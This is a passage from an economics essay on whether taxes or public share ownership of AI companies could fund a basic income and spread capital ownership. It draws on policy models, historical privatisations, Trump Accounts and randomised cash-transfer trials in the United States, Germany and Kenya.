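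Nayebi's example is a payment of $12,000 to each adult, which would have cost about 11% of American GDP in 2024. He assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks, that no new tasks appear for people, and that costs absorb 60% of AI income. He starts with a public share of 14.5%, an estimate of the federal profits tax rate that American companies actually pay. He calculates that, to fund the payment, AI must become 5.6 times as productive as pre-AI automation at the tasks machines can do, or 3.2 times as productive if the public share is 33%.

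However, the first of these results is impossible. After costs, 40% of AI income remains, and the government collects 14.5% of that, or 5.8% of AI income. Even if AI capital received all national income, the government would collect only 5.8% of GDP, about half of what the payment costs. Nayebi's formula produces a threshold only because it does not limit AI capital's income to the size of the economy.

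| Public share | Nayebi's productivity threshold | AI capital income needed, as % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% (current American rate) | 5.6 | 190% |
| 22% (Norwegian tax rate) | 4.2 | 125% |
| 29.7% (Japanese rate for large companies) | 3.5 | 93% |
| 33% | 3.2 | 83% |

At these costs, no public share below 27.5% can pay for the scheme, however capable AI becomes. A lower share would be enough only if the economy grew and the payment did not. This strengthens Nayebi's main argument that more capable AI will not fund a basic income unless the public has a large claim on what it earns. If the state owned half of every AI company and also collected the 14.5% tax, its share would be about 57%, and AI capital would need to earn 48% of GDP.

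The 60% cost share is the weakest assumption. Nayebi based it on estimates of OpenAI's margins, and the share could fall quickly. Much of the cost is also income for chip makers, energy companies and their workers, which the government can tax separately.

Nayebi also finds that a basic income is easier to fund when a few companies dominate AI, because those companies earn more rent, which the state can share out. He does not recommend monopoly. With more competition, the state would have less profit to tax, but people would receive part of the gain as lower prices.

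### What different taxes do to wealth

An income tax can pay for a basic income and still do little to spread wealth. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Leonard Wossnig simulated 2,000 households that differ in how well their investments perform. Households whose investments keep doing well become richer than the rest. With no government, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63. A 30% income tax that pays for a basic income lowers it only to 0.58, while a 2% yearly wealth tax lowers it to 0.15.

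The income tax and the basic income change what households receive each year, but they leave existing fortunes in place, and people spend most of their grants. These two policies may reduce income inequality much more than these figures suggest. The wealth tax takes part of every fortune each year, including part of the shares themselves. Most of its effect comes from the first percentage point of tax, which brings the Gini down to 0.19. Rates above 2% don't reduce inequality further, but they do drive more wealth abroad.

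The simulation allows for tax avoidance and for capital leaving the country, but it still overstates how effective the wealth tax would be. It assumes that the state receives shares at book value, that their price doesn't fall, and that private companies can be valued without difficulty. Wossnig describes the size of the effect as an upper bound. The result also comes after 600 periods with the same tax, far longer than any government could promise.

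In the simulation, governments that tax enough come to own most of the economy's capital. The Gini covers only what households still own, so it falls partly because the largest fortunes have passed to the state. The low Gini therefore does not mean that ordinary households end up owning the machines. To make everyone an owner, the government would have to give the shares to citizens.

### Whether a basic income would slow automation

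A payment funded from profits may not change how many jobs companies automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models companies that replace workers who are also their customers. Suppose AI does a $50,000 job for $15,000, saving the employer $35,000 before installation costs. The worker replaces 30% of her lost pay from another source, so her income falls by $35,000. She used to spend half of her income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $17,500 in sales. If the industry has ten equal companies, the one that dismissed her bears only $1,750 of this loss.

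Each company therefore automates more than the companies would choose if they decided together. With these numbers and very many competitors, they automate twice as much. Both owners and workers end up worse off than if all the companies had automated less, but no company gains by automating less on its own.

A basic income adds the same amount to a company's sales whether or not the company dismisses a worker, so it doesn't change the company's incentive to automate. A proportional tax on profits doesn't change that incentive either. If automating raises a company's profit from $100 to $110, the company keeps $77 instead of $70 after a 30% tax, so automating still pays. Giving workers shares in the profits reduces the problem, because they spend some of the money in the industry, but doesn't remove it. In the model, only a tax on each automated job does. In the ten-company example, that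 tax would be $15,750 per job, which is the part of the lost sales that falls on competitors.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they model only one kind of basic income. A benefit that replaces part of a dismissed worker's pay does reduce excess automation, because it keeps up her spending. A negative income tax does this automatically, since it pays more as earnings fall. A basic income funded by an income tax has the same effect, because it leaves people with the same net income as a negative income tax. With a 40% tax rate, someone who loses a $50,000 salary loses $30,000 after tax and transfers. The government then has to recover the other $20,000 from people who would have spent less of it than the worker, such as wealthy shareholders.

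The model supports taxing automation but doesn't estimate how much automation is excessive. Its basic version assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, which overstates the lost sales. An automation tax also conflicts with Korinek and Lockwood's advice not to tax machines that businesses use, though they accept an exception while policy can still steer inventors towards machines that help workers. Once labour has lost most of its value, the tax would reduce output and save few jobs worth having.

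### Countries that import their AI

Most countries have no leading AI company to tax. A British firm that uses an American model pays a licence fee to a company abroad and deducts it from its taxable profit, so Britain doesn't collect corporation tax on that money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes that these fees include economic rent worth about 13% of the importing country's output. That figure is a guess about a mature industry, and the leading AI companies were still making losses when the paper appeared in June 2026.

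The simulation compares several ways to tax the income:

| Tax | Revenue, as % of output | Foreign-owned share of capital at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue earned in the country | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The robot tax is easy to collect because robots stay where they work, but it misses the rent from AI models, which the levy on AI revenue and the tax on licence fees would capture. Even so, revenue of 4% of output would cover less than a third of the $12,000 payment, which would cost 13% of output in the United States. The levy and the licence-fee tax would also meet resistance. Tax treaties usually limit charges on cross-border fees to well under 30%, and the United States has objected to Britain's existing 2% tax on digital services.

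If the country collects nothing, foreign AI companies use the rent to buy its other assets and end up with 69% of its capital. This result depends on the assumption that they can spend the rent only on assets in that country. If they took it home as goods and services instead, the country would still lose the income but keep more of its companies. A domestic wealth tax does not help in either case because the owners live abroad, though a US wealth tax would reach the many who live in the United States.

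Countries that compete for data centres by offering low taxes make the problem worse. Nayebi suggests that importing countries require companies to report what they earn there, and that these countries audit the companies jointly. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal, similar to Altman's, to base each company's contribution to a capital fund on its sales in the country.

An importing country can also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's fund does. It then receives part of the profit wherever the companies record it, without needing foreign governments' permission to tax them. But it has to pay the market price for the shares. If they return 5% a year, a country that loses 13% of its output in licence fees would need a holding worth 2.6 times its yearly output to make up the loss. Norway's fund is larger than that relative to the country's economy, but Norway had decades of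 oil revenue to build it.

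## Deciding whether people may sell their shares

A public fund's managers can decide when to sell its shares, but a government that gives people shares in their own names has to decide whether those people may sell. If they may, the shares may end up with a few buyers. A ban on selling keeps ownership spread out, but it makes the shares more like a benefit than property, because the holder gets dividends and perhaps a vote but cannot sell to raise money or to get out of her investment in a company she distrusts.

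Selling is often sensible for the person who does it. Suppose a woman has $10,000 of shares that earn 5% a year, and owes $10,000 on credit cards at 20%. If she sells the shares and pays off the debt, she gives up $500 a year in earnings but saves $2,000 a year in interest. Sales like hers would mostly move shares from poor people to rich people, since the poor have most of the expensive debts and the rich have most of the money to buy shares. If 5% of the remaining small shareholders sold all their shares each year for good reasons like this and never bought more, only 36% of the original group would still own shares after 20 years.

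A permanent ban would keep all of them as shareholders, but it would cost this woman $1,500 a year.

### Rules between free sale and a ban

A lock-up forbids sales for a fixed period. It gives people time to learn what their shares are worth, and it stops everyone from selling at once and driving down the price. It also delays the concentration of ownership, though not by much. With a five-year lock-up, 46% of the shareholders in the example would still own shares after 20 years, compared with 36% without one.

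Governments can also allow sales only at certain ages or for certain uses, such as education, a first home or retirement. These rules encourage people to replace their shares with something else of lasting value. But somebody has to check how people use the money, and the check is easy to get around. A family that would have paid for college anyway can sell its shares to cover the tuition and spend its savings on a car.

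Any limit on selling shares also needs a limit on borrowing against them. Suppose a man cannot sell his shares for ten years, and they pay him $500 a year. A lender who wants a 15% return would give him about $2,500 today for all ten payments, which are worth about $3,900 at 5% interest. He would still legally own the shares, but the lender would receive the income. Trammell and Ho suggest that a government might restrict borrowing against a basic income for the same reason, and compare this to the American ban on borrowing against Social Security. But such limits would also prevent a person with a good business idea from using her main asset to raise money for it.

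A claim can also end at death, so that the holder receives the income for life and the state then passes the shares to someone just coming of age. This prevents large inheritances and provides shares for each new generation. But a holder who cannot leave her shares to anyone may prefer a company that pays high dividends now to one that invests for the future.

### Roemer's coupons

The American economist John Roemer combined several of these rules in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). He wanted companies to compete in markets while ownership stayed roughly equal. *Equal Shares* (Roemer, 1996) describes an economy with two kinds of money. People buy goods with ordinary money and can buy shares only with coupons, and they may not exchange one for the other.

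Suppose a country's companies are worth 1,000 coupons per person. A woman receives 1,000 coupons when she comes of age. If a robot maker's shares cost 10 coupons each, she can buy 100 of them. They pay her dividends in dollars and let her vote for some of the directors. If the price rises to 15 coupons, she can sell her shares for 1,500 coupons and buy shares in other companies. She cannot sell them for dollars, or give her shares or coupons to her son. When she dies, her shares and coupons go back to the state, which gives them to others.

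A billionaire therefore cannot buy her out. She can still get rid of her shares in a badly run company, so share prices continue to show which managers are doing well. *Peut-il y avoir un socialisme après le communisme ?* (Roemer and others, 1993) gives this as the reason for keeping a share market. Holdings can become unequal as some people choose better investments than others, but this inequality ends when they die.

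Under this scheme, a company cannot raise dollars by selling shares. It has to borrow from state banks or get the state to give it dollars for the coupons it has received. The state would therefore have great influence over which companies could grow. This would worry anyone who hopes share ownership will protect people from the government.

People would also look for ways to turn coupons into cash. A company could sell all its machines and pay out the proceeds as dividends, leaving its shareholders with dollars and worthless shares. Old people and people in debt would have good reason to buy shares in such a company. Roemer's scheme also restricts international capital flows, because people might otherwise cash in their coupons through foreigners. Bactra Review's *A Future for Socialism* considers him too confident that software could reliably stop cheating.

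Coupons might suit a public stake in AI companies better than a whole economy. If the public owned half of each company, coupons could cover that half while the other half traded for dollars. Companies could still sell new shares to investors. But secret sales would be very tempting. If an ordinary share cost $100 and the holder of a coupon share could not legally sell it for dollars, she and a buyer would both gain from a secret sale at $50.

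### What happened to vouchers in Russia and the Czech Republic

Russia let people sell with almost no restrictions. From October 1992, the government gave every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could sell it for cash, exchange it for company shares or hand it to an investment fund. Consumer prices rose more than 25-fold that year, destroying most people's savings, and many therefore sold their vouchers quickly. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who helped to design the programme, calculated in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that, at voucher prices, all of Russian industry was worth roughly $12 billion, about as much as one large American company.

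When Russia privatised its companies, workers and managers could buy shares in their own companies on special terms, and by 1994 they owned about two-thirds of a typical privatised company. Managers and outside investors then bought many of the workers' shares. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky found in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (2005) that 22 owners controlled about two-fifths of the surveyed industry, measured by sales. Resale explains only part of this concentration. In 1995 the government pledged its stakes in some of the largest oil and metal companies to a few bankers in return for loans. It never repaid them, so the bankers got the companies cheaply.

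Czechs paid about a week's wages for 1,000 points to bid for shares in two rounds between 1992 and 1994. Most people handed their points to investment funds, which collected about 70% of the points in the first round. One fund manager, Viktor Kožený, attracted hundreds of thousands of people by promising them ten times their money. The funds' managers controlled companies whose profits belonged to other people, and some sold the companies' assets cheaply to their own businesses, which Czechs called tunnelling. The country did not set up a securities regulator until 1998. By the end of the decade, the largest shareholder in a typical company privatized this way owned about half of it.

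Recipients of shares in a listed American AI company would be much harder to cheat, because they could look up the price every day and the company would have to publish audited accounts. Shares in private start-ups would be riskier, because few outsiders know what they are worth. But the pressure to sell could be as strong as in Russia if people received their shares just after losing their jobs. As in the Czech case, a few managers could also end up controlling the companies even if millions of people received the dividends, because people who hand their shares to a fund usually hand over the votes too.

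### Alaska Native corporations

When Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples in 1971, it gave them shares in corporations and barred them from selling those shares for 20 years. It divided about 44 million acres and $962.5 million among 12 regional corporations and some 200 village corporations. Most Alaska Natives alive on 18 December 1971 received 100 shares in a regional corporation and 100 in a village corporation.

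As the end of the ban approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land. Congress therefore changed the law in 1988 so that the ban continues unless a corporation's shareholders vote to end it. No regional corporation has ended the ban, and Alaska Natives still own these corporations more than 50 years after the settlement.

The ban did not ensure that the shares were worth much. Several corporations lost large sums in their early years, and Bering Straits, one of the 12 regional corporations, went bankrupt in 1986. Its shareholders could not sell their shares before the bankruptcy. Other corporations grew into some of the largest companies in Alaska. The law reduced these differences by requiring each regional corporation to share 70% of its mineral and timber income with the others.

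People born after the settlement did not automatically receive shares. Some inherited them, and others had to wait for their corporation to vote to issue new ones. Several corporations have issued shares that end when the holder dies. A scheme for AI shares would face the same problem within a few years, because it would have to provide for every new child.

Alaska shows that a ban on selling shares can keep ownership spread out for decades, and that shareholders may keep the ban even when they have the power to lift it. But the Alaska Native shares represented land on which families had lived for generations, and people would probably sell shares in a chip designer more readily. Unlike Alaska Native shareholders, the public would also see signs of bad management in an AI company's share price, because the company would have other shareholders who could sell.

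### Grants to young adults

In *The Stakeholder Society* (1999), the American law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed giving young adults $80,000 each, funded at first by a 2% annual tax on wealth. Most would receive the money in four annual payments of $20,000 and could spend it as they liked. People who had not finished high school would have less control over the money. Those who could afford it would repay the grant with interest at death, and these repayments would help fund later grants.

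Critics object that some people would waste the money. A 22-year-old might spend it all within a year and have nothing left for the next 60 years. Ackerman and Alstott call this stakeblowing, and reply that adults have a right to make their own mistakes, as the children of rich parents already do. The political theorist Stuart White argues that people differ in their ability to manage money, so equal grants may lead to unequal lives unless schools prepare everyone to use them.

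The objection is stronger in an automated economy. In 1999, someone who had wasted an $80,000 grant could still earn a living. If wages disappeared, she would depend on other people or the state, which would probably have to support her anyway. Even a careful recipient could not live on the grant, which would pay only $4,000 a year at a payout rate of 5%.

Many people with money in Britain's Child Trust Fund did not know they owned anything. The government deposited at least £250 for each child born between September 2002 and January 2011, and £500 for children from poorer families, until it cut the amounts in 2010. Nobody could withdraw the money until the child turned 18, and then the young person could spend it on anything. If parents did not open an account within a year, the tax office opened one for them.

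In 2024, the tax office reported that about 670,000 people aged 18 to 22 had not claimed their accounts, roughly a quarter of everyone whose account had matured. The unclaimed accounts held an average of about £2,200. The money had stayed invested, but providers of the standard account could charge up to 1.5% a year, or £33 on the average balance.

### Trump Accounts

The United States began its own version, Trump Accounts, on 4 July 2026. Congress created these investment accounts for children in the 2025 tax law. The Treasury pays $1,000 into the account of each US citizen born from 2025 through 2028 if a parent asks for it. Other children under 18 can have an account but do not get this deposit. Families, employers and others can add a total of up to $5,000 a year, and large charitable gifts do not count toward that limit.

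Money in a child's Trump Account must stay in funds that track an index of mainly American companies until the end of the year in which the child turns 17. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Proposes First Operational Rules for 'Trump Accounts'* reports that the funds may not use borrowed money or charge more than 0.1% a year, and that almost no one can withdraw money during this period. According to the IRS, the American tax agency, the law also excludes indexes of a single industry, so parents cannot choose a fund made up only of AI companies.

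The IRS (2026) proposals apply most of the usual rules for an individual retirement account to a Trump Account from the year the child turns 18. The owner may then sell her investments and withdraw the money, but she generally pays income tax on it, plus a 10% penalty if she is under 59½. Some uses are exempt from the penalty, including college and up to $10,000 for a first home. If she pledges any of the account as security for a loan, the law treats the pledged part as withdrawn. Trump Accounts therefore combine a lock-up with rules on age, use and borrowing. The penalty is mild for small accounts, though. Someone who withdrew $4,000 at 18 to buy a car would pay a $400 penalty, plus any income tax.

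### How many children have the money

Before October 2026, parents had to sign their children up for Trump Accounts, and the Treasury had processed only about 5.6 million forms for some 73 million eligible children. *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account* (Tronco, 2026) reports that the Treasury then opened accounts automatically for more than 60 million others. But a parent still has to claim the account before the child can receive the $1,000 or any money from relatives.

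By early December, about 1.7 million children had received the $1,000, roughly a quarter of those eligible, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). More than 27 million accounts held a total of over $9 billion, or about $330 each, which left some 43 million empty. The computer maker Michael Dell and his wife Susan had put $250 into each of 25 million accounts, mostly in less wealthy areas. CBS News' *Michael Dell says over 90% of Trump Accounts he helped fund* reports that more than nine in ten of these were unclaimed by parents.

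Primack (2026), in *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly*, suggests three reasons for the slow take-up. Many parents have not heard of the accounts, some dislike the president's name on them, and claiming one takes many clicks, photographs and personal details. Take-up may improve, because parents claimed nearly a million accounts over the Thanksgiving weekend and most tax-filing services will offer the option in 2027. In Britain, the government's deposit arrived even if the parents did nothing, but for now an American child misses the growth on the $1,000 until her parents claim the account. The deposits also end with children born in 2028 unless Congress renews them.

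### Who gains most

Rich families can gain more from the accounts because they can afford to add more. If investments earn 8% a year, the accounts of three children who each receive the $1,000 at birth would grow as follows, before inflation:

| Family adds each year | Value at 18 | Yearly income at a 5% payout rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4,000 | $200 |
| $500 | $22,700 | $1,140 |
| $5,000 | $191,000 | $9,560 |

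Washington Monthly gives almost the same figure for families that pay in the maximum, and notes that earlier "baby bond" proposals included extra deposits or matching payments for poorer children. A 2026 commentary in Fortune cites research from the New School, a university in New York, which concludes that the accounts may widen the wealth gap for this reason.

The programme itself widens the gap less than the table suggests. A family that can save $5,000 a year would probably have saved much of it anyway, and the Cato Institute finds that other savings accounts often have better tax advantages. It concludes that for most Americans the accounts are valuable as a welfare programme. On this view, the $1,000 matters more than the tax break, which makes the low take-up more serious.

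The deposit is far too small to replace a basic income. The government's calculator projects that $1,000 could grow to $243,000 by age 55, but only if shares return more than 10% a year. At 7%, it would grow to about $41,000, which would pay about $2,070 a year at a 5% payout rate.

### Gifts of company shares

Since September, donors have also been able to give company shares to the accounts. SpaceX, which Sanders's levy would cover, plans to give one new share to each active account, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has promised another from his own holding. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*, values the two shares together at about $255 per child. If all 70 million accounts qualified, the new shares would reduce existing owners' stakes by about 0.5%.

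Almazora (2026), in *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test*, reports that families cannot refuse donated shares and in most cases cannot sell them for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first. A newborn's parents would therefore wait five years, while a 17-year-old who received a share in December could sell it within weeks. Parents who sell after five years must keep the proceeds in the account's index funds until the child is old enough to withdraw them, so, as under Roemer's scheme, they can exchange the shares for other investments but not for cash to spend.

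According to the Treasury's regulations, donors hope the waiting period will make families feel they have a stake in the company. The wait also protects donors, because millions of sales at once could lower the share price. But for a child with little else, the rule concentrates savings in one company, and her parents cannot sell even if they see the company getting into trouble. Lin calculates that the new shares would reduce existing owners' voting power by only about 0.1%, because SpaceX has another class of shares with ten votes each. Musk would still control about 82% of the votes.

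## Checking whether people who receive cash come to own assets

A government that does not want to make rules about selling shares could pay people cash and let them choose whether to buy capital. Whether they become owners depends on how much they save. Suppose a woman receives the $12,000 guarantee every year, invests $4,000 of it and earns 5% a year above inflation. After 20 years she has about $132,000, which would pay her $6,600 a year at a payout rate of 5%. If she invests only $400 a year, she has about $13,000, which would pay her $660 a year.

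Three large trials show what people did with regular payments. In each, researchers chose recipients at random and compared them with similar people or villages that received little or nothing.

| | United States | Germany | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizer | OpenResearch | Mein Grundeinkommen | GiveDirectly |
| Recipients | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 in low- and modest-income households | 107 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | About 23,000 adults in 195 villages |
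| Comparison group | 2,000 people who received $50 a month | 1,580 people | 100 villages |
| Payment | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month, tax-free | About $23 a month per adult, or about $500 at once |
| Duration | 2020 to 2023 | 2021 to 2024 | 2 or 12 years for the monthly payments, from 2018 |

### Where $1,000 a month went

The American recipients lived in Texas and Illinois, mostly around Dallas and Chicago. Their household income averaged just under $30,000 a year, so the payment raised it by about 40%. The typical household had about $800 in financial assets, and its debts about equaled its total assets.

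Over three years, each recipient got $34,200 more than a member of the comparison group. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, estimated how this changed what people owned and owed:

| | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Bank savings | +$800 |
| Retirement accounts | −$400 |
| Other investment accounts | +$500 |
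| All financial assets | +$1,000 |
| Homes, cars, businesses and other real assets | −$200 |
| Debt | +$1,800 |
| Net worth | −$1,000 |

These estimates are imprecise, and none differs reliably from zero. The researchers can still rule out a rise in net worth of more than about $5,700, a sixth of the extra money. They found no sign that recipients built up businesses, and recipients were no more likely than the comparison group to own a home. Much of the extra debt was car loans, perhaps because recipients could now afford a down payment.

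For each dollar they received, households reported spending 33 cents more and earned 22 cents less. Another 47 cents are unaccounted for. Bartik and colleagues think people spent most of this and forgot to report it, since surveys usually miss some spending. Even if net worth rose by $5,000, recipients would have spent about two-thirds of the money within the three years.

Many recipients saved for a while. Their largest balance at any point was $2,369 higher than the comparison group's, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. One recipient, Kendra, had built up about $10,000 but spent nearly $7,000 on a lawyer to get child support from her son's father. Another, Maureen, was saving for her first home when she fell ill and had to pay $25,000 in medical bills. On average, recipients' net worth was about $1,000 above the comparison group's in the second year and about $2,800 below it in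 the third.

Both women were probably better off for having the savings. But an emergency fund that people have to empty every few years does not turn into capital. The payments ended in October 2023, and their effect may have changed since then. In July 2026, Bartik, Broockman and colleagues posted their plan for measuring net worth and other outcomes up to March 2026, *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”*, on the AEA RCT Registry.

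A smaller trial in Compton, California, had a different result. In *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income*, Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues (2024) compared 695 low-income households that received an average of about $500 a month for two years with 1,402 that did not. In *The Design and Impact of Cash Transfers*, Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that after 18 months, recipients had $333 a month less in other income than the others and spent $302 a month less, excluding major purchases such as cars. Taken at face value, these figures leave about $470 a month for major purchases, saving and paying off debt. The Jain Family Institute's *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* calls the evidence that households paid down debt only indicative. If they did, that was probably sensible, but paying off debt makes people less poor without giving them any capital.

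### Why the German recipients saved more

German recipients saved €779 a month, compared with €332 in the comparison group, a difference of more than a third of the payment. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, also found that the payments increased recipients' total assets and did not change their debt. By the end, the share of people with less than €10,000 in assets was 14 percentage points lower among recipients than in the comparison group.

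The two trials paid similar amounts for the same length of time, but to people in very different positions. About 94% of the Germans had paid work, and on average they owned about €25,000 and saved nearly €300 a month. The German trial excluded people with net incomes below €1,100 a month and those on long-term unemployment benefits. Each German also lived alone when the trial began, while an American recipient's $1,000 went to a household of three on average. Health insurance covers nearly everyone in Germany, so an illness like Maureen's would have been much less likely to use up a recipient's savings.

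The Basic Income Pilot Project's *First financial stability, then solidarity* reports that recipients spent about as much as people who earned the same total income from work. This suggests that people treat a basic income like any other income, and save from it if their total income is comfortably above what they need. If so, people with no other income would save little from a basic income that covered not much more than their living costs.

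Even at the German rate of saving, a recipient would take a long time to replace the payment with income from capital. Saving €447 a month for three years adds up to about €16,000, which would pay €67 a month at a payout rate of 5%. A recipient who kept saving that amount each month and earned 5% a year would need about 27 years to own enough capital to pay herself €1,200 a month.

The surveys asked about savings and assets as a whole, so they did not distinguish bank deposits from shares. The trial had only 107 recipients, so the researchers can be confident that saving rose but less sure by how much. When the surveys ended, 18 months after the last payment, most of the improvement in recipients' mental health had lasted. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the financial reserves people had built up may be part of the reason.

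### Monthly payments and lump sums in Kenya

People in Kenya who received cash used it to acquire productive assets. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, promised adults in 44 villages a monthly payment for 12 years. In another 80 villages it made the same payment for two years, and in 71 others it gave each adult about $500 in two instalments two months apart. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of the villages from late 2019 and early 2020, when all three groups had received about the same amount. The two groups with monthly payments differed only in that one expected ten more years of them.

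In the villages with 12-year payments, the number of non-farm businesses rose by 25%, and their revenue after costs nearly doubled, without counting the family's own labour as a cost. Most of the growth was in shops. Villages with lump sums did at least as well, but villages with two-year payments gained noticeably less.

Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Opening a shop takes a large sum at the start, banks lend little, and savings lose value while people accumulate them. In a simulation where households receive about $3,000 over two years and a business costs $2,900, lump-sum households invest at once. Households with 12-year payments save up and invest later, because they'll have more money to put into the business once it is running. Those with two-year payments never invest, since the money would run out soon after they had saved enough. If the business costs only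 $1,450, all three groups invest immediately. (These amounts are in dollars adjusted for Kenya's lower prices.)

Many people turned their monthly payments into lump sums through savings clubs, Michigan Public (2023) reported. If twelve neighbours each pay in $5 a month, a different one takes home $60 each month until all have had a turn. Members with early turns in effect borrow from those still saving for theirs. People with 12-year payments increased their yearly contributions to these clubs by about a fifth of the transfer, much more than the other groups. The long guarantee probably also made them safer members, because the others knew they could keep paying after their turn.

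A 12-year payment costs about six times as much as a two-year one, so lump sums created businesses far more cheaply than 12-year payments did. People also seem to prefer lump sums. When an earlier GiveDirectly programme let households choose between a lump sum and smaller payments with the same total value, most took the lump sum.

Paying less often does not necessarily have the same effect in a rich country. *How Would Americans Respond to Direct Cash Transfers?* (Roll, Constantino and colleagues, 2022) reports survey experiments in which people planned to put more towards savings, debts and durable goods when payments were larger, and less when they were more frequent. The Compton trial tested actual behaviour by paying half of its recipients twice a month and the other half every three months. The more frequent payments improved access to food, but the researchers found no other difference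 in the main outcomes. A quarterly payment of about $1,500 may be too small to start a business or buy a home in California.

Kenyan households in the three groups added between $580 and $1,150 to their assets other than land, out of about $3,000 received. These amounts include household goods as well as livestock, equipment and savings. The gap in these assets between better-off and poorer households in the same village also narrowed, most of all where the cash came as a lump sum. But owning capital is riskier than keeping money in a bank. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) reports a later survey of the villages, by which time recipients had lost the extra income from their new businesses. A fund that owned shares in thousands of companies would have spread that risk.

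A village shop also earns money only if somebody works in it. Like the carpenter's hammer, it makes its owner's labour more valuable, so much of the profit is really a wage. Livestock and farm tools are similar. The trial is good evidence that poor people will invest when they see an opportunity that pays well, but weak evidence about whether they would buy shares in a company that did not need their work.

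### Lottery winners and heirs

Larger windfalls make people more likely to become shareholders. *Windfall Gains and Stock Market Participation* (Briggs, Cesarini, Lindqvist and Östling, 2021) followed Swedish lottery players through official wealth records. Winning about $150,000 raised the probability of owning shares by 12 percentage points among people who had owned none. A prize worth more than 12 years of the $12,000 guarantee therefore led only about one in eight of them to buy shares. Winning had no clear effect on whether existing shareholders kept owning shares.

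A standard economic model predicted that far more of the winners would buy shares than did, even if starting to invest cost them as much as $31,000 in money and trouble. Lack of money was therefore not the main reason the others didn't buy. Briggs and colleagues think many people are too pessimistic about the returns on shares. If so, a government could spread share ownership more effectively by teaching people about investing, or by putting their money into an index fund unless they opted out, than by sending larger cheques.

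Most lottery studies measure spending, and they suggest that people spend small prizes fastest. Bartik and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian winners by Fagereng, Holm and Natvik (2021), who estimated that people spent about 58% of their winnings in the first year and 85% by the third. Winners of small prizes who had little in the bank spent everything within a year, while winners of large prizes with plenty of savings spent slightly less than half. A monthly payment to poor people is more like the small prizes.

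Heirs also spend much of what they receive. Druedahl and Martinello (2022), in *Long-Run Saving Dynamics*, studied Danes who could not have planned for their inheritance because their parents had died suddenly. Ten years later, only about a third of the inheritance was left. The heirs' wealth had moved back towards its path before the death, as if they wanted to keep a certain reserve and not much more.

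In Sweden, inheritances at first reduce relative wealth inequality, because even a modest sum is large for an heir who owns little. Nekoei and Seim (2023) found in *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?* that this effect reverses within a decade, because less wealthy heirs use up their inheritances while wealthy heirs keep theirs. An equal grant of capital could also reduce inequality only temporarily if people were free to spend it.

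Giving people shares instead of money may not help much, at least if they can sell them. Andersen and Nielsen (2011), in *Participation Constraints in the Stock Market*, also studied inheritances after sudden deaths in Denmark. Most households that inherited a substantial sum did not enter the stock market, and most of those that inherited shares sold all of them. An inherited portfolio often consists of shares in a few companies that the parent chose, so selling can be prudent. But these households had other savings and little pressure to sell, unlike people who might receive shares after losing their jobs.

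### Less need for savings

A guaranteed income can also reduce the wealth that people already have, because they need less precautionary saving, which is money kept in case they lose their income. Suppose a woman spends $2,000 a month and keeps $12,000 in the bank so that she can live for six months without a wage. If a basic income or a negative income tax guarantees her $1,000 a month, she needs only $6,000 and can spend the rest.

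People seem to save less when the state insures them. *Unemployment Insurance and Precautionary Saving* (Engen and Gruber, 2001) compared American workers whose unemployment benefits replaced different shares of their wages, and estimated that halving the benefits would increase the average worker's financial assets by about 14%. *Private Wealth Across European Countries* (Fessler and Schürz, 2015) found that households in 13 countries tended to own less where the government spent more on welfare. The difference was proportionally largest for households with little wealth, so private wealth tended to be more unequal in generous welfare states. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence of cause and effect, because countries with large welfare states differ in many other ways, including how many people rent their homes.

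The poorest people have almost no precautionary savings to lose, as the American trial showed. The very rich save mainly for other reasons, so the guarantee would hardly change how much they save. Saving would therefore fall most among people in the middle, which would leave a larger share of the nation's capital with the rich. But people who no longer need a large reserve can take more risk with the rest of their money. The woman in the example might keep $6,000 in the bank and buy shares with the other $6,000. She would then own more capital than before with the same wealth.

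*Universal Basic Income* (Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández, 2024) models the long-run effects of paying every American household a yearly income at the poverty line. In the model, the higher taxes that fund the payment reduce the reward for work and education, while the guaranteed income reduces the need to save. Over time, the economy has less capital and a less skilled workforce, so tax rates have to rise further. Most adults alive when the payments begin would gain, especially older workers without a degree, but later generations would prefer to be born into an economy without the payment.

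Daruich and Fernández also used the model to study automation, which they treated as a higher risk of being unable to find work. A basic income then helps workers whose skills have lost their value and who cannot retrain. They conclude that it may be useful during a transition but is not the best policy in the long run. This conclusion depends partly on people's skills still being very valuable. If machines did nearly all the work, the loss of skills would matter much less and the loss of capital would matter more.

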